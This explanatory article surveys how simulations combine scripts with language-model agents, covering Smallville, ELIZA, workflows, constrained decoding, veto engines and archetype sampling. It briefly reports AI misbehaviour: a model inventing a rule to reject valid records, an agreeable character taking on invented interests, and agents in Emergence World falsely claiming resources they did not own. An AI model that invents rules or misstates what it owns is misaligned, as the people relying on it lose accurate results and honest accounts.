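# Scripted and open-ended language-model agents in simulations: predictability, control and realism

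## Scripts, free generation and the designs between them

Large language models now play many roles in simulations, including townsfolk in video games, partners for rehearsing difficult conversations, and citizens of artificial societies in which social scientists test theories. A language-model agent is a simulated character whose words, and often whose choices, come from such a model. Its designer has to decide how much of the character's behavior to fix in advance. In *free generation*, the designer gives the model a description of a person and lets it write whatever follows. The designer can instead use a *script*, which is any structure set in advance that limits or selects what the agent does, such as a sequence of steps, a list of permitted actions, a formula or a written life story. Many designs use *bounded agency*, in which the model determines some of the agent's behavior and a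 script determines the rest.

Whether a script makes an agent more predictable but less realistic depends on what "predictable" and "realistic" mean. Each word covers several properties, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

### From text to agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A sampling procedure draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025), a framework for using language-model agents in social science, repeats a description of these models as "pattern-completion engines". The phrase describes this process well enough, but it understates what current models can do.

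Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable words. Suppose a character has said "I will pay you", and the model gives "tomorrow" a probability of 0.6, "soon" 0.3 and "never" 0.1. A temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the three words get about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at *T* = 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of "tomorrow" approaches one. A single unlikely word such as "never" can change the rest of the conversation, because the model computes every later token from a text that includes it.

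A model on its own only continues text. It becomes an agent when ordinary code runs it in a loop. At each step the code collects what the character can see, looks up records of earlier events, puts both into the prompt and asks the model for an action. It then carries out the action in the simulated world and saves the result to memory for the next step. Haase and Pokutta match this loop to the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the military strategist John Boyd described. A bare model takes part only in the acting phase, while memory, goals and planning add the other phases. In their email example, a bare model summarises a message on request, while a full agent watches the inbox, resolves calendar conflicts and sends follow-ups that nobody asked for.

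### Simulations built from rules

Researchers simulated people long before language models existed. In an *agent-based model*, many individual agents act and interact, and the researcher observes the collective result. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) names three components: the agents, with their attributes and ways of deciding; the environment, which constrains them; and the interactions. The agents in most such models have been *rule-based*, meaning that their actions follow from hand-written rules. A well-known pedestrian model treats walkers rather like particles. One force pulls each walker towards a destination, and other forces push the walker away from neighbours and obstacles.

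Rule-based agents need not be deterministic. Gao and colleagues' survey includes stochastic models, in which an agent's next step is drawn from a probability distribution, as it is with a language model. A researcher writes the probabilities for a rule-based agent and can look them up, whereas a language model's probabilities come from training and nobody has a list of them.

Gao and colleagues argue that rule-based agents cope badly with tasks that need long planning and do not transfer well between settings. An agent built for a financial market, for example, may be useless in a simulated social campaign. A language model can react to a situation for which nobody wrote an instruction. In their 2023 survey, Gao and colleagues also credited language-model agents with "human-level intelligence". But a simulation needs agents that behave as people do, and even an agent with human-level intelligence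 may not. One response is the *hybrid simulation*, which combines language-model agents or decisions with rule-based ones.

### Smallville

The study that set the pattern for free generation appeared in April 2023. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, populated Smallville, a small simulated town in the manner of the game The Sims, with 25 characters. For each they wrote one paragraph on the character's work, family and opinion of the neighbours. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT that is now long out of date. (Verbs such as "invited" and "remembered" are a shorthand when applied to these characters, as Park and colleagues were careful to point out.)

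The difficulty was coherence over time. When the researchers described a student named Klaus Mueller to the model and asked what he should do at a given hour, it sent him to lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one, since each answer made sense taken alone. So they kept a memory stream for every character, a dated list in plain English of everything the character had done or noticed. The list soon outgrew the prompt, and a retrieval function chose which records the model would see. It added up three scores, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

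- recency, which decayed by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the last retrieval of the record;
- importance, a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigned when the record was new (cleaning a room got 2, asking out a crush got 8);
- relevance, the similarity between the record and the present situation, computed from numerical representations of the two texts.

The characters also used the stream to reflect and plan. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the code showed the model the latest 100 records and asked which general questions it could answer from them. The code stored the resulting conclusions as new memories, which Park and colleagues called reflections. The model also wrote each character a plan for the day in five to eight parts, then broke it into hours and then into pieces of 5 to 15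 minutes. At every step, the code told the model what the character had just seen and asked whether the character should continue with the plan or react.

The researchers wrote into the description of one character, Isabella Rodriguez, that she intended to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café. Their only other setup for the party was to give another character, Maria, a crush on a third, Klaus. Over two game days, Isabella invited guests and decorated, Maria asked Klaus to come with her, and twelve characters besides Isabella heard about the party. Five of them came. Three of the other seven cited conflicts when interviewed, and four expressed interest but had never put the party in their plans. News that a character named Sam Moore was running for mayor spread from Sam alone to eight of the 25 characters. Park and colleagues observed that in a conventional game, a developer would have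 had to script the behaviour of tens of characters by hand to stage such a party.

Park and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which a hundred participants watched replays of the characters' lives and ranked sets of interview answers by how believable they were. The full system scored 29.89 on a rating scale derived from the rankings. The test included *ablations*, versions of the system with parts removed to see what those parts contributed. The score was 26.88 without reflection, 25.64 without reflection or planning, and 21.21 with no access to the memory stream at all. Answers that crowdworkers had written in the characters' voices scored 22.95, but Park and colleagues offered these only as a check on basic competence. The workers were improvising as characters someone else had invented, and four of the 25 had to be replaced because their answers fell short, so the comparison doesn't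 show that the agents were more lifelike than people. Nobody compared the town with a record of how real neighbours spread news or turn up to parties.

The agents' mistakes are also instructive. Some started having lunch in the bar once they learned it existed. Some walked into a one-person bathroom that was already occupied, or into shops after closing time. Isabella rarely turned down suggestions for her party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and eventually claimed an interest in literature that nobody had given her. Park and colleagues suspected that she was so agreeable because of instruction tuning, the stage of training that makes a model helpful and polite. If so, the characters still had regular patterns of behavior without a hand-written script, but these came from the model.

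Smallville was also partly scripted. Code fixed the loop and the thresholds, and the model chose each character's destination step by step, only from places on a stored map. Free generation still involves some structure, so it is better understood as one end of a range.

### What "script" meant before

The word "script" was used in computing long before language models. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a conversation program that looked for keywords in a typed sentence and rearranged the sentence by rule. Given "It seems that you hate me", one rule recognises only "you" and "me" and picks out the words between them, and a second puts those words into a stock reply, "What makes you think I hate you". Weizenbaum called the keywords and their rules the script, and stressed that a script was data, separate from the program, so a user could replace it with another. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane,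 Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes getting the original code running again in December 2024. The program printed "WHICH SCRIPT DO YOU WISH TO PLAY" when it started.

ELIZA's most famous script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum picked that role because a therapist who hears about a boat ride can reply "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant. Patients credit the program with understanding it lacks. DOCTOR is early evidence that scripted agents can seem lifelike, though the effect depends heavily on the role.

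In the following decade the term moved into psychology. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, used "script" for what a person knows about mundane situations and "plan" for the more general knowledge needed for novel ones. The standard example is a restaurant visit, which Schank divided into four scenes (entering, ordering, eating, exiting) in *Using Knowledge to Understand*. He defined a script there as "a predetermined sequence of actions that define a situation". He wanted a program to understand stories by filling in the steps that a storyteller leaves out.

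*Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) tested whether people share such sequences by asking Stanford undergraduates to list what people generally do on various routine occasions. The 33 students assigned the restaurant mentioned 730 actions in total, and only four of those were mentioned by just one student. The lists record what a rather uniform group expects people to do, so they are weak evidence of what people actually do. Still, they suggest that people see a fair amount of ordinary life as scripted, which gives some reason to doubt that scripted behavior must be unrealistic.

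Game developers use a different device, the *state machine*, which is a set of named states with rules for when a character moves between them. A typical example, given in *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025), is a guard who patrols an area until he discovers the player, then follows them. *Amorphous Fortress* (2023) lists Pac-Man and Half-Life among the many games that have used state machines. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes one that controls the goalkeeper in EA SPORTS FC 25. The sudden switches between states are noticeable and make the goalkeeper's movement less realistic.

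In *Three States and a Plan*, an account of the shooter F.E.A.R., Orkin (2006) contrasted state machines with planners. A state machine prescribes what a character does in every situation. With a planner, the developer supplies goals and a set of possible actions, and the planner works out the order at run time. Orkin gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier fired his gun, the assassin dropped from a wall and used his fists, and the rat, which had no attack action, kept patrolling.

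### Who decides: a customer and a blacksmith

Orkin's contrast extends easily to language models. An agent's goal, its next action and its words may each come from either the script or the model.

Suppose a farmer in a simulated village comes to collect her plough from the blacksmith. The repair costs five coins and she has two. In Schank and Abelson's terms, her script has broken down. The restaurant script, as Bower and colleagues print it, similarly lists "Customer has money" among its entry conditions. The farmer now needs a plan. Schank's sketch of how to get an object that someone else controls includes asking, bargaining, threatening and stealing, and uses questions such as whether the person is honest to choose among them. Say the farmer has eight options: ask for credit, offer a day's work, offer a hen, haggle, borrow from a neighbour, go home without the plough, threaten the blacksmith,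 or steal the plough.

| Version of the farmer | Goal | Next action | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully scripted | script | script | script |
| Partly scripted | script | model, from two permitted actions | model |
| Free | model, from her description | model | model |

In the fully scripted version, the code compares the customer's two coins with the plough's price of five, prints "I shall come back on market day", and moves her out of the forge. If the blacksmith calls after her that she can take the plough and pay later, she keeps walking, because the script has no rule for an offer of credit.

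The partly scripted farmer has a fixed goal, to get the plough back honestly, and two permitted actions, asking for credit and offering a day's work. The model picks one and writes what she says. She can respond to much of what the blacksmith says, but she can act in only those two ways. If he proposes to take her hen instead, the model can write a discussion of the hen but cannot complete the trade.

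The free version gives the model a paragraph about a proud widow who hates to owe money, plus the conversation so far. She may offer the hen unprompted or invent a rich brother. In an unlucky sample, she may also hand over three coins she does not have, unless code checks her purse, which reintroduces a small amount of scripting. Designers can also choose other intermediate designs, such as having a script select the action and the model only phrase it.

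### Five qualities, and a measure for one of them

*Repeatability* means getting the same output again from the same input and settings. With the temperature at zero and everything else held constant, the free farmer may offer her hen in every run, although small differences in hardware and software can still change the output. But repeatability doesn't let anyone predict what she will do when the input changes, and she might threaten the man if the price were six coins instead of five.

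An agent is *predictable* if one can say in advance what it will do in a new situation. The partly scripted farmer is predictable but not repeatable. Her sentences vary from run to run, but one can say beforehand that she will ask for credit or offer work, whatever the price. Predictability does not require certainty. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, use the example of a cat that likes to push things off tables. Its owner cannot be sure that the cat will push a particular mug, but knows its habits well enough to move the mug.

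An agent has *controllability* if changing a setting changes its behaviour as intended. The fully scripted farmer is as predictable as an agent can be, but she has no settings, so someone has to rewrite her script to make her bolder. The free farmer might be controllable but unpredictable. If the designer changes "meek" to "quarrelsome" in her description, the number of threats across a hundred runs may rise as intended, while the outcome of the next run remains unpredictable.

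People use "realistic" for both of the remaining qualities. *Believability* is how lifelike observers judge an agent to be, which is what the Smallville rankings measured. *Fidelity* is how closely the simulated behaviour matches recorded human behaviour. Suppose the blacksmith's ledger shows that 70% of customers who came up short asked for credit, 20% went home and 10% offered work. A rule-based farmer who picks her action using those percentages and speaks one of three stock sentences will match the ledger but won't seem lifelike. The free farmer, who has a sick child and speaks with emotion, may seem lifelike to everyone, but if she offers the hen in all of a hundred runs, her behaviour doesn't match the ledger. Even the rule-based farmer's fidelity is limited, since she could get the percentages right while the wrong customers ask for credit.

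Entropy, which comes from information theory, is a standard measure of predictability. The *entropy* of a choice, measured in bits, is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the options, where *p* is the probability of each. A choice among eight equally likely actions has an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions, each halving the options, can identify the action chosen. A script that leaves two equally likely actions reduces the entropy to 1 bit, and the fully scripted farmer's choice has 0 bits once her money and the price are known. Raising the temperature increases entropy. In the example of "tomorrow", "soon" and "never", it is about 0.86 bits at a temperature of 0.5, 1.30 at 1 and 1.50 at 2.

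The length of the list sets only the maximum entropy. If the free farmer asks for credit 95% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven actions, her entropy is about 0.43 bits, less than half that of the partly scripted farmer who picks between two actions by coin toss. So a free agent can be easier to predict than a scripted one, if someone has run it often enough to learn its habits and those habits hold in the new situation. The partly scripted farmer's entropy is also far more than 1 bit when measured over sentences instead of actions.

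Entropy also shows why more predictability does not always mean more fidelity. The customers in the ledger have an entropy of about 1.16 bits. A farmer at 0 bits is more predictable than the people she represents, and one who chooses evenly among all eight actions, at 3 bits, is less predictable. Yet matching the customers' entropy would prove little on its own, because a village in which 70% of the customers steal, 20% threaten and 10% haggle has the same entropy.

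## Workflows, action lists and plans fixed in code

A designer can script the farmer at the forge in ordinary code, without changing the model or the paragraph that describes her. The code can control when the model runs, which answers it may give, whether the simulation carries them out, and how many agents share each answer. These designs differ in what they leave to the model.

| Script | What goes in | What the code decides | What the model decides |
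|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | the case at hand and an expert's procedure | the order of steps and every branch | the content of a few steps |
| Closed action list | the agent's situation and the permitted actions | which answers are possible | which of them to give |
| Engine with a veto | the action the model proposes | whether it happens, and with what effect | what to attempt |
| Stored plan | today's plan and a library of old ones | whether an old plan fits | the plan, and its steps if nothing fits |
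| Archetype | the traits of a group and current conditions | each agent's group and final draw | how likely the group is to act |

### Workflows that call the model at set points

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, describe a workflow system that they built at Alibaba. It diagnoses software faults and plans trips, so it contains no simulated people, but a simulation designer would use the same mechanism. Their running example is a Java program that has run out of memory:

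1. An expert writes the diagnostic procedure as a program, including the order of steps and the conditions for each branch. This program is the "blueprint".
2. An engine runs the program. It reads the memory statistics, and if the area for long-lived data is more than 90% full, it follows the branch for a memory leak.
3. At a few points the program calls the model with a narrow task, such as naming the three objects that take up the most memory, and demands the answer in a fixed format.
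4. Code checks the format and goes on to whichever step the program specifies. The model never chooses the next step.

At the forge, such a program would compare the farmer's two coins with the price of the plough, call the model to write a request for credit, call it again to classify the blacksmith's answer as yes, no or counter-offer, and branch on the result. The model could word her request in any way, but the farmer could never steal the plough, because the program has no step for stealing.

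Qiu and colleagues' main test was TravelPlanner, a benchmark with 1,000 requests for itineraries. A plan passes only if it meets the traveller's explicit demands, such as a budget, and some unstated common-sense ones, such as returning to the starting city and not visiting the same restaurant twice. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model throughout, 35.56% of the blueprint's plans passed. That was about twice the 18.00% for the best rival, ATLAS, a team of cooperating agents from Google. ReAct, in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting, scored 10.40%.

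The gain comes from filtering the options before the model sees them, as the restaurant rule shows. ReAct broke this rule 156 times, while the blueprint never broke it because it keeps a list of restaurants already used and removes them from the options.

To test whether the blueprint did better only because it contained rules the other systems lacked, Qiu and colleagues wrote the same rules into those systems' prompts and ran 100 trips. The blueprint scored 37.20, ATLAS 24.50 and ReAct 17.00, which supports the claim that a rule works better in code than in a prompt. The ranking is more trustworthy than the reported percentages. The paper defines this score as the average of two satisfaction rates, but on the full benchmark those rates average about 71 for the blueprint, so it is unclear why a matched sample should give 37. The paper's headline claim is a 96% cut in commonsense violations,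 from 275 with ATLAS to 11 with the blueprint. Yet by its own figures only 54.44% of the blueprint's plans passed every commonsense check, and 11 violations cannot explain about 456 failed plans.

A workflow enforces only the rules written into it. The blueprint broke explicit demands more often than ATLAS did, 336 times against 265, because it focused on unstated rules and lacked checks for things like the budget. Its lead over ATLAS was also smaller with a better model, falling from about 18 points with the weaker model to 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now old, and a current one might narrow the gap further.

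Qiu and colleagues also report that the blueprint's advantage over ATLAS grows with the length of the trip. The blueprint passed 52.1% of three-day trips and 24.6% of seven-day trips, compared with 22.3% and 7.8% for ATLAS. Its pass rate therefore rose from about 2.3 to 3.2 times that of ATLAS, although its lead fell from about 30 percentage points to 17.

Results on two further benchmarks suggest when a fixed procedure helps. On household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated home, the blueprint completed 97.0% of tasks and ReAct 91.0%, though the blueprint needed more steps. On the simulated experiments of ScienceWorld, the blueprint solved 17 of 30 tasks and ReAct solved 13. Both systems failed at growing plants and working out genetics, which require an agent to discover something that no procedure could list beforehand.

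In production, the most useful parts of the workflows were the checks that stopped them from going ahead. Copying a server's memory freezes the server, so one workflow first checks that the server has stopped handling customers. Engineers copied memory from a live server about six times a quarter before that check was added, and never afterwards. A second workflow, for crashes in an Android app, stops without drafting a report if it cannot trace the crash to known code, and false alarms fell from about 30% to 8%. These before-and-after figures come from a company's own operations, without a control group. But when the researchers removed individual checks, the model invented a memory leak from an empty file, which is decent evidence that the checks mattered.

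Writing a blueprint took moderate effort. The two production workflows run to 332 and 290 lines of code. Of 53 workflows that engineers wrote with a model, more than 90% worked within five rounds of dialogue, and the slower cases included some with contradictory business rules. A blueprint for a simulated person would probably take more effort. Engineers can base a crash-diagnosis workflow on an existing manual, but no manual describes how, for example, a proud widow behaves when she is three coins short.

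If the Android workflow receives a type of crash it doesn't cover, it stops and reports that it has no handler, which is what an engineer wants. In a simulated village, a farmer with the same kind of gap in her script keeps walking when the blacksmith offers her credit, because the script includes no response to the offer.

### Closed lists of typed actions

A designer can loosen the script by letting the model choose every step from a list. Each choice is usually a *typed action*, a record whose named fields each take one kind of value, such as an hour, a verb or a place. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior*, Chu, Terhorst and colleagues (2025) used such records for 11 consumers in a town with ten locations. A fried chicken shop cut its prices by 20% midweek, and the researchers observed where the agents ate.

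The model, DeepSeek-V3, received each agent's location, energy, money and memories, and returned a day's plan in JSON, a text format with named fields that code can read. A typical record gives the time as 12, the action as "eat" and the target as "Local Diner". Code then moved the agent, calculated the price and checked whether it could pay.

One evening's record gave the time as 19, the action as "eat" and the target as "new bistro near Oak View Condos", for dinner with Sophie. The record was correctly formatted and dinner with a friend was a sensible plan for 7 p.m., but the town had no bistro. Other agents set out to buy a smoothie that no shop sold. The planning prompt, about 7,100 characters long, listed the locations, and Chu and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by telling the model to choose only from that list. Because the restriction existed only in the instructions, the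 model could still write anything.

These mistakes left agents short of food. Agents lost energy every hour and regained it by eating, so one that headed for a bistro that didn't exist, or counted a cup of coffee as breakfast, grew weaker. At zero energy an agent could no longer move or act, and the researchers called it a "dead agent". They added code that prompted the model for a new plan, with stricter instructions about food, when an agent's energy fell below 20 units. If that failed and energy reached zero, the code moved the agent home, where it recovered after a night's sleep.

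The rescue rule kept the simulation going, but it may also have affected the result, because the study measures where agents buy meals and the rule pushes hungry agents to buy them. The chicken shop's revenue rose 51% from the second day to the third, from $100.60 to $152.11, and some of that increase could come from the rule rather than the discount.

Chu and colleagues suggest *constrained decoding* as a remedy, which prevents the model from giving answers that aren't on the list, such as "New bistro". Before the model picks each token, software works out which tokens can still lead to a permitted answer. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum *Z*, so that they again add up to one.

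The mask can distort the relative probabilities of the permitted options, which matters more in a simulation than in most other uses. Suppose the permitted places are The Coffee Shop and Local Diner. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Local" 0.4. After "The", it gives "new bistro" 0.9 and "Coffee Shop" 0.1. Without the mask, it would choose the bistro 54% of the time, the diner 40% and the coffee shop 6%. Removing the bistro and rescaling would give the diner 87% of the visits and the coffee shop 13%. But the mask works one token at a time, so it allows "The" and then leaves the coffee shop as the only option. The coffee shop therefore gets 60% of the visits and the diner 40%.

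Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the mask never lowers the probability of the correct answer, provided that answer is on the permitted list. Its probability goes from *P* to *P*/*Z*\*, where *Z*\* is the product of the sums *Z* along the way to that answer and is never more than one. In the example, the diner stays at 40% and the coffee shop rises from 6% to 60%. The guarantee is useful for exam questions, but a simulated town has no correct answer, only proportions to match, and the mask sends many agents to the coffee shop who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A designer can avoid the distortion by numbering the places, with one token per number, so that the mask acts only once.

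#### What a fixed format costs

Practitioners have also worried that forcing a model to follow a format makes it reason worse. Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that models were less accurate when they reasoned in JSON than in free text. Much of the later research attributed this to the mask, which blocks any token that would break the format.

In newer measurements, most of the accuracy loss comes from requesting a format rather than from masking. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic and asked for answers in four formats. For the six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast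 and GPT-5.4 nano) gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points when the prompt asked for a format. These were small, cheap models, so a current model probably loses little accuracy when it has to produce well-formed JSON.

GPT-5.4 nano was the one exception. When a mask forced it to write XML, an older markup format, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with phrases about how to proceed and never did the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had covered structured output only in JSON.

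When the open models answered in free text first and converted the answer in a second call, they regained most of the accuracy they had lost. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and held the prompt and expected format constant, which better isolates the effect of masking. Under these conditions, masking matched or beat free output. It helped most when it ruled out answers that could not be right, with gains of up to 17.4%. In one task, the model has to join the last letters of four names, and a mask that permits only four-letter answers raised the smallest Qwen3 model's score from 60.7% to 66.1%. Limiting an agent to a list of places that exist is the same sort of constraint. Constraining the reasoning itself had mixed results. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but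 it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

The practical lesson is to let the model reason freely and impose a fixed format only on the short record at the end. It is less clear how far this applies to simulated people. Unlike a mathematics problem, a simulated shopper's decision has no known answer, and neither study measured whether a format changes what the shopper buys.

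Requiring a fixed output format may make agents' dialogue worse. When Lee and colleagues asked for essays and other open-ended writing in LaTeX, a typesetting markup, a judging model rated the prose 4 to 16 points lower on a 100-point scale, even after software had removed the markup. Hidden reasoning before the answer did not close the gap. Simulated characters would rarely need to write in LaTeX, but Chu and colleagues' agents returned their dialogue and intended actions in a single JSON record. Generating the dialogue in a separate call would be safer.

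### An engine that can refuse

An action can be on the list but impossible at the moment. An agent that chooses to eat at the diner may have no money or be on the other side of town. An engine that can reject actions stores positions, money and stock in ordinary data structures and checks each proposed action against them before carrying it out. Without such checks, Smallville's agents walked into closed shops and an occupied bathroom.

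Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, work through a design for farmers who irrigate during a drought. They have not run it, but it shows the division of labour well. The engine computes soil moisture and tracks each farm's water allowance. A small language model then scores three quantities between 0 and 1, taken from a psychological account of how intentions form: the farmer's attitude *A* to irrigating, the social norm *SN* among the neighbours, and the farmer's perceived control *PBC*. The engine combines them into an intention:

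*I* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*SN* + *w*₃*PBC*, where the weights add up to one.

It calculates the proposed withdrawal by multiplying *I* by the amount of water the crop needs. Finally, it reduces the proposal if the pond is too low, the pump would exceed its legal flow or the authorities have suspended the farm's rights.

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the farmer's intention is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.67. If the crop needs 300 cubic metres of water, the farmer proposes 0.67 × 300 = 201. If the pond holds 150, the farmer gets only that much, and the river downstream changes accordingly.

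Designs differ in what the code does after it rejects an action. *GenWorld* (2026), a city simulation, builds a finite list of candidate actions for the agent's present situation, has a rule or a model pick one, and substitutes a fixed default if the pick fails a check. Because rules and models answer in the same form, researchers can compare them directly. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of how morality evolves, cancels the rejected action. Its last check covers whether two agents are close enough to interact, whether the actor has enough health, and whether another agent has just taken the resource. The model gets no second try, but the failure is added to the agent's history, so later prompts can include it.

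How the engine handles an impossible action affects realism. If a farmer tries to spend three coins she doesn't have, she can react to the embarrassment only if the engine cancels the payment rather than sending her home by default. Defaults also make it less clear what a simulation is testing. If the default is used in half of all decisions, half of the behaviour comes from a hand-written rule, so the results should include how often the engine refuses an action.

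The engine needs to be code, because a language model in that role makes up rules. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests models as substitutes for the program that runs an environment. In one case, a user submits three wildlife sightings by three observers, each more than eleven days after the last. The real program accepts all three, but all six models get the outcome wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejects every sighting as a duplicate made within one minute, applying a rule that the program does not contain. The error is hard to spot because the rule would be reasonable for a wildlife database.

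Code can also be too strict. An engine can sensibly block actions that break physical or accounting rules, such as pumping water from an empty pond. It generally shouldn't block illegal actions, because people can and do take them, as when they pump water during a ban. In Taillandier and colleagues' design, the attitude score takes account of possible fines, and the norm score depends on whether neighbours obey the restrictions. Yet the engine caps every withdrawal at the legal limit, so no farmer can ever be fined or see a neighbour defy the restrictions. A study of compliance would need an engine that allows illegal withdrawals and then perhaps penalises them.

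Some simulations let agents make their own laws. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes one called Emergence World, a town where language-model agents vote and have more than 120 tools. One research question was how far agents keep shared rules without enforcement, and the results depended heavily on the model. In a world of ten Grok agents, all died within four days. Ten GPT-5-mini agents also died out, but with little violence, and all ten Gemini agents survived amid conflict and damage to property. An engine that blocked every crime would have hidden much of this. A ledger is still useful in such a simulation because it prevents agents from spending money they don't have, even if they lie about having it. Taillandier and colleagues note that agents in the town sometimes claimed resources they did not own.

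They worry most that such hybrids invite what they call *physics washing*, where an accurate model of the river makes the whole simulation look rigorous, including farmers' scores that nobody has compared with real farmers. To test for this, they propose replacing the language model with the simplest rule that fits the same data and running everything again. If the seasonal totals agree within a margin fixed in advance, the language model has added no explanation. This could easily happen in the irrigation example. Once the pond holds only 150 cubic metres, every intention of 0.5 or more produces the same withdrawal, so it makes no difference whether the language model gives a score of 0.6 or 0.9.

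### Decisions made once and reused

All of these designs can call the model again for every agent at every step, so the cost grows with the number of agents. A designer can reduce it by storing decisions and reusing them later or applying them to many agents at once.

*Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reuses the steps of earlier plans in a version of Smallville. The model still writes each character's plan. Code then converts the plan's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with earlier plans in a collection called the *lifestyle policy*. If the similarity to an old plan exceeds 0.97, where 1 is the maximum, the code checks that the objects the old plan needs are present and in the right state. If they are, the character repeats the old steps. Otherwise the model works out new steps, and the code stores them if they succeed.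 For example, when Klaus plans to wake up and complete his morning routine, the code finds an earlier plan to wake up and get ready for the day. Klaus then stretches, washes, brushes his teeth and leaves for the library without another call to the model.

Over two game days in a town of three agents, the library alone cut token use to 40.2% of the original. The full system, which also shortened the background material for conversations, cut it to 31.1%. In a town of 25, the full system cut token use only to 42.7%, because agents meet by chance more often, and conversations and reactions still need the model. In VirtualHome, where one agent spends a day alone in a simulated house, token use fell to 3.4%. A language model judged the success rate there to be 85.0% with the library and 87.0% without it. These token figures exclude the earlier runs that filled the library.

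GPT-4 rated the characters' activities as about equally human with the library (3.21 on a five-point scale) and without it (3.13). No human raters took part in that comparison. The library's main drawback is that a character carries out similar plans in identical ways day after day, which a reader of one day's log would hardly notice.

Yu and colleagues argue that the characters' behavior had little variety to begin with. When they ran the three-person town repeatedly, the characters eventually stopped producing new kinds of activity. Random token sampling changed how actions were worded more than what the characters did. Yu and colleagues conclude that a large enough library could cover everything the characters would ever do in that town. If so, the free agents were already quite predictable. However, the model was GPT-3.5 and the town was tiny, so the finding may not hold for a current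 model in a richer setting.

They also widened the agents' range of behavior by having their code insert a random memory into the prompt, a technique they call mind wandering. When Isabella's prompt included the fact that the toilet was idle, she added cleaning it to her preparations for the Valentine's party. The technique barely changed token use.

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, took the other route and shared decisions among agents. They simulated all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each week every agent had to decide whether to isolate at home and whether to go to work. Agents with the same age band, gender, income band and district would produce the same prompt, so the researchers treated them as one *archetype*:

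1. The code fills in a prompt with the archetype's traits, local case numbers, the length of the pandemic and any stimulus payment.
2. It asks the model the same yes-or-no question *M* times. The share of yes answers is the archetype's probability *p*.
3. Every agent in the group draws its own answer at random, with a probability *p* of yes.

With *K* archetypes and *A* questions, this takes *K* × *A* × *M* queries per step, regardless of population size. About 400 queries were enough for one weekly decision by the whole city.

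Suppose one million agents are grouped by 5 districts, 6 age bands, 2 genders and 4 income bands, which makes 240 archetypes. Asking each archetype two questions, three times each, takes 240 × 2 × 3 = 1,440 queries a week. Asking every agent each question once would take 2 million, nearly 1,400 times as many. Over a year, the totals are about 75,000 and 104 million.

The saving lasts only while agents differ little from one another. With ten occupations, the count rises to 14,400 a week. Each yes-or-no fact about an agent's past, such as whether she has been ill, can double it, so seven such facts may raise it to 1.8 million. If every agent has her own life story, there are as many archetypes as people and the saving disappears.

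To measure accuracy, Chopra and colleagues fitted three versions of the simulation to data from the winter of 2020–21 and had them forecast what came next. Two of the versions used a language model, GPT-3.5, and could query it up to 300 times per step. The errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Agents | Number simulated | Error, unemployment | Error, infections |
|---|---|---|---|
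| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.59 | 95.17 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 41.05 | 2,914.73 |
| One query per agent | 300 | 56.98 | 4,311.70 |

Archetypes also needed 95% less running time than individual queries. The table strongly supports using archetypes at a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that querying agents individually makes the results worse. The 300 individually queried agents had to represent a city of 8.4 million, and a larger sample might well have outperformed the archetypes if the budget had allowed it. In a separate check against labour statistics, the archetypes' decisions to work rose and fell with the real figures in three of the five boroughs. The model's training data may also have included information about the pandemic, a problem that Chopra and colleagues acknowledge.

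Individual variation is limited because three yes-or-no answers can give only four values of *p*: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the model would say yes 90% of the time, there is a 73% chance that all three answers are yes, in which case all of the roughly 4,200 people in the group go to work. Adding more people does not fix this, though errors in different groups partly cancel in the total for the city. More repeats help, and GPT-3.5's results improved markedly when the researchers increased *M*.

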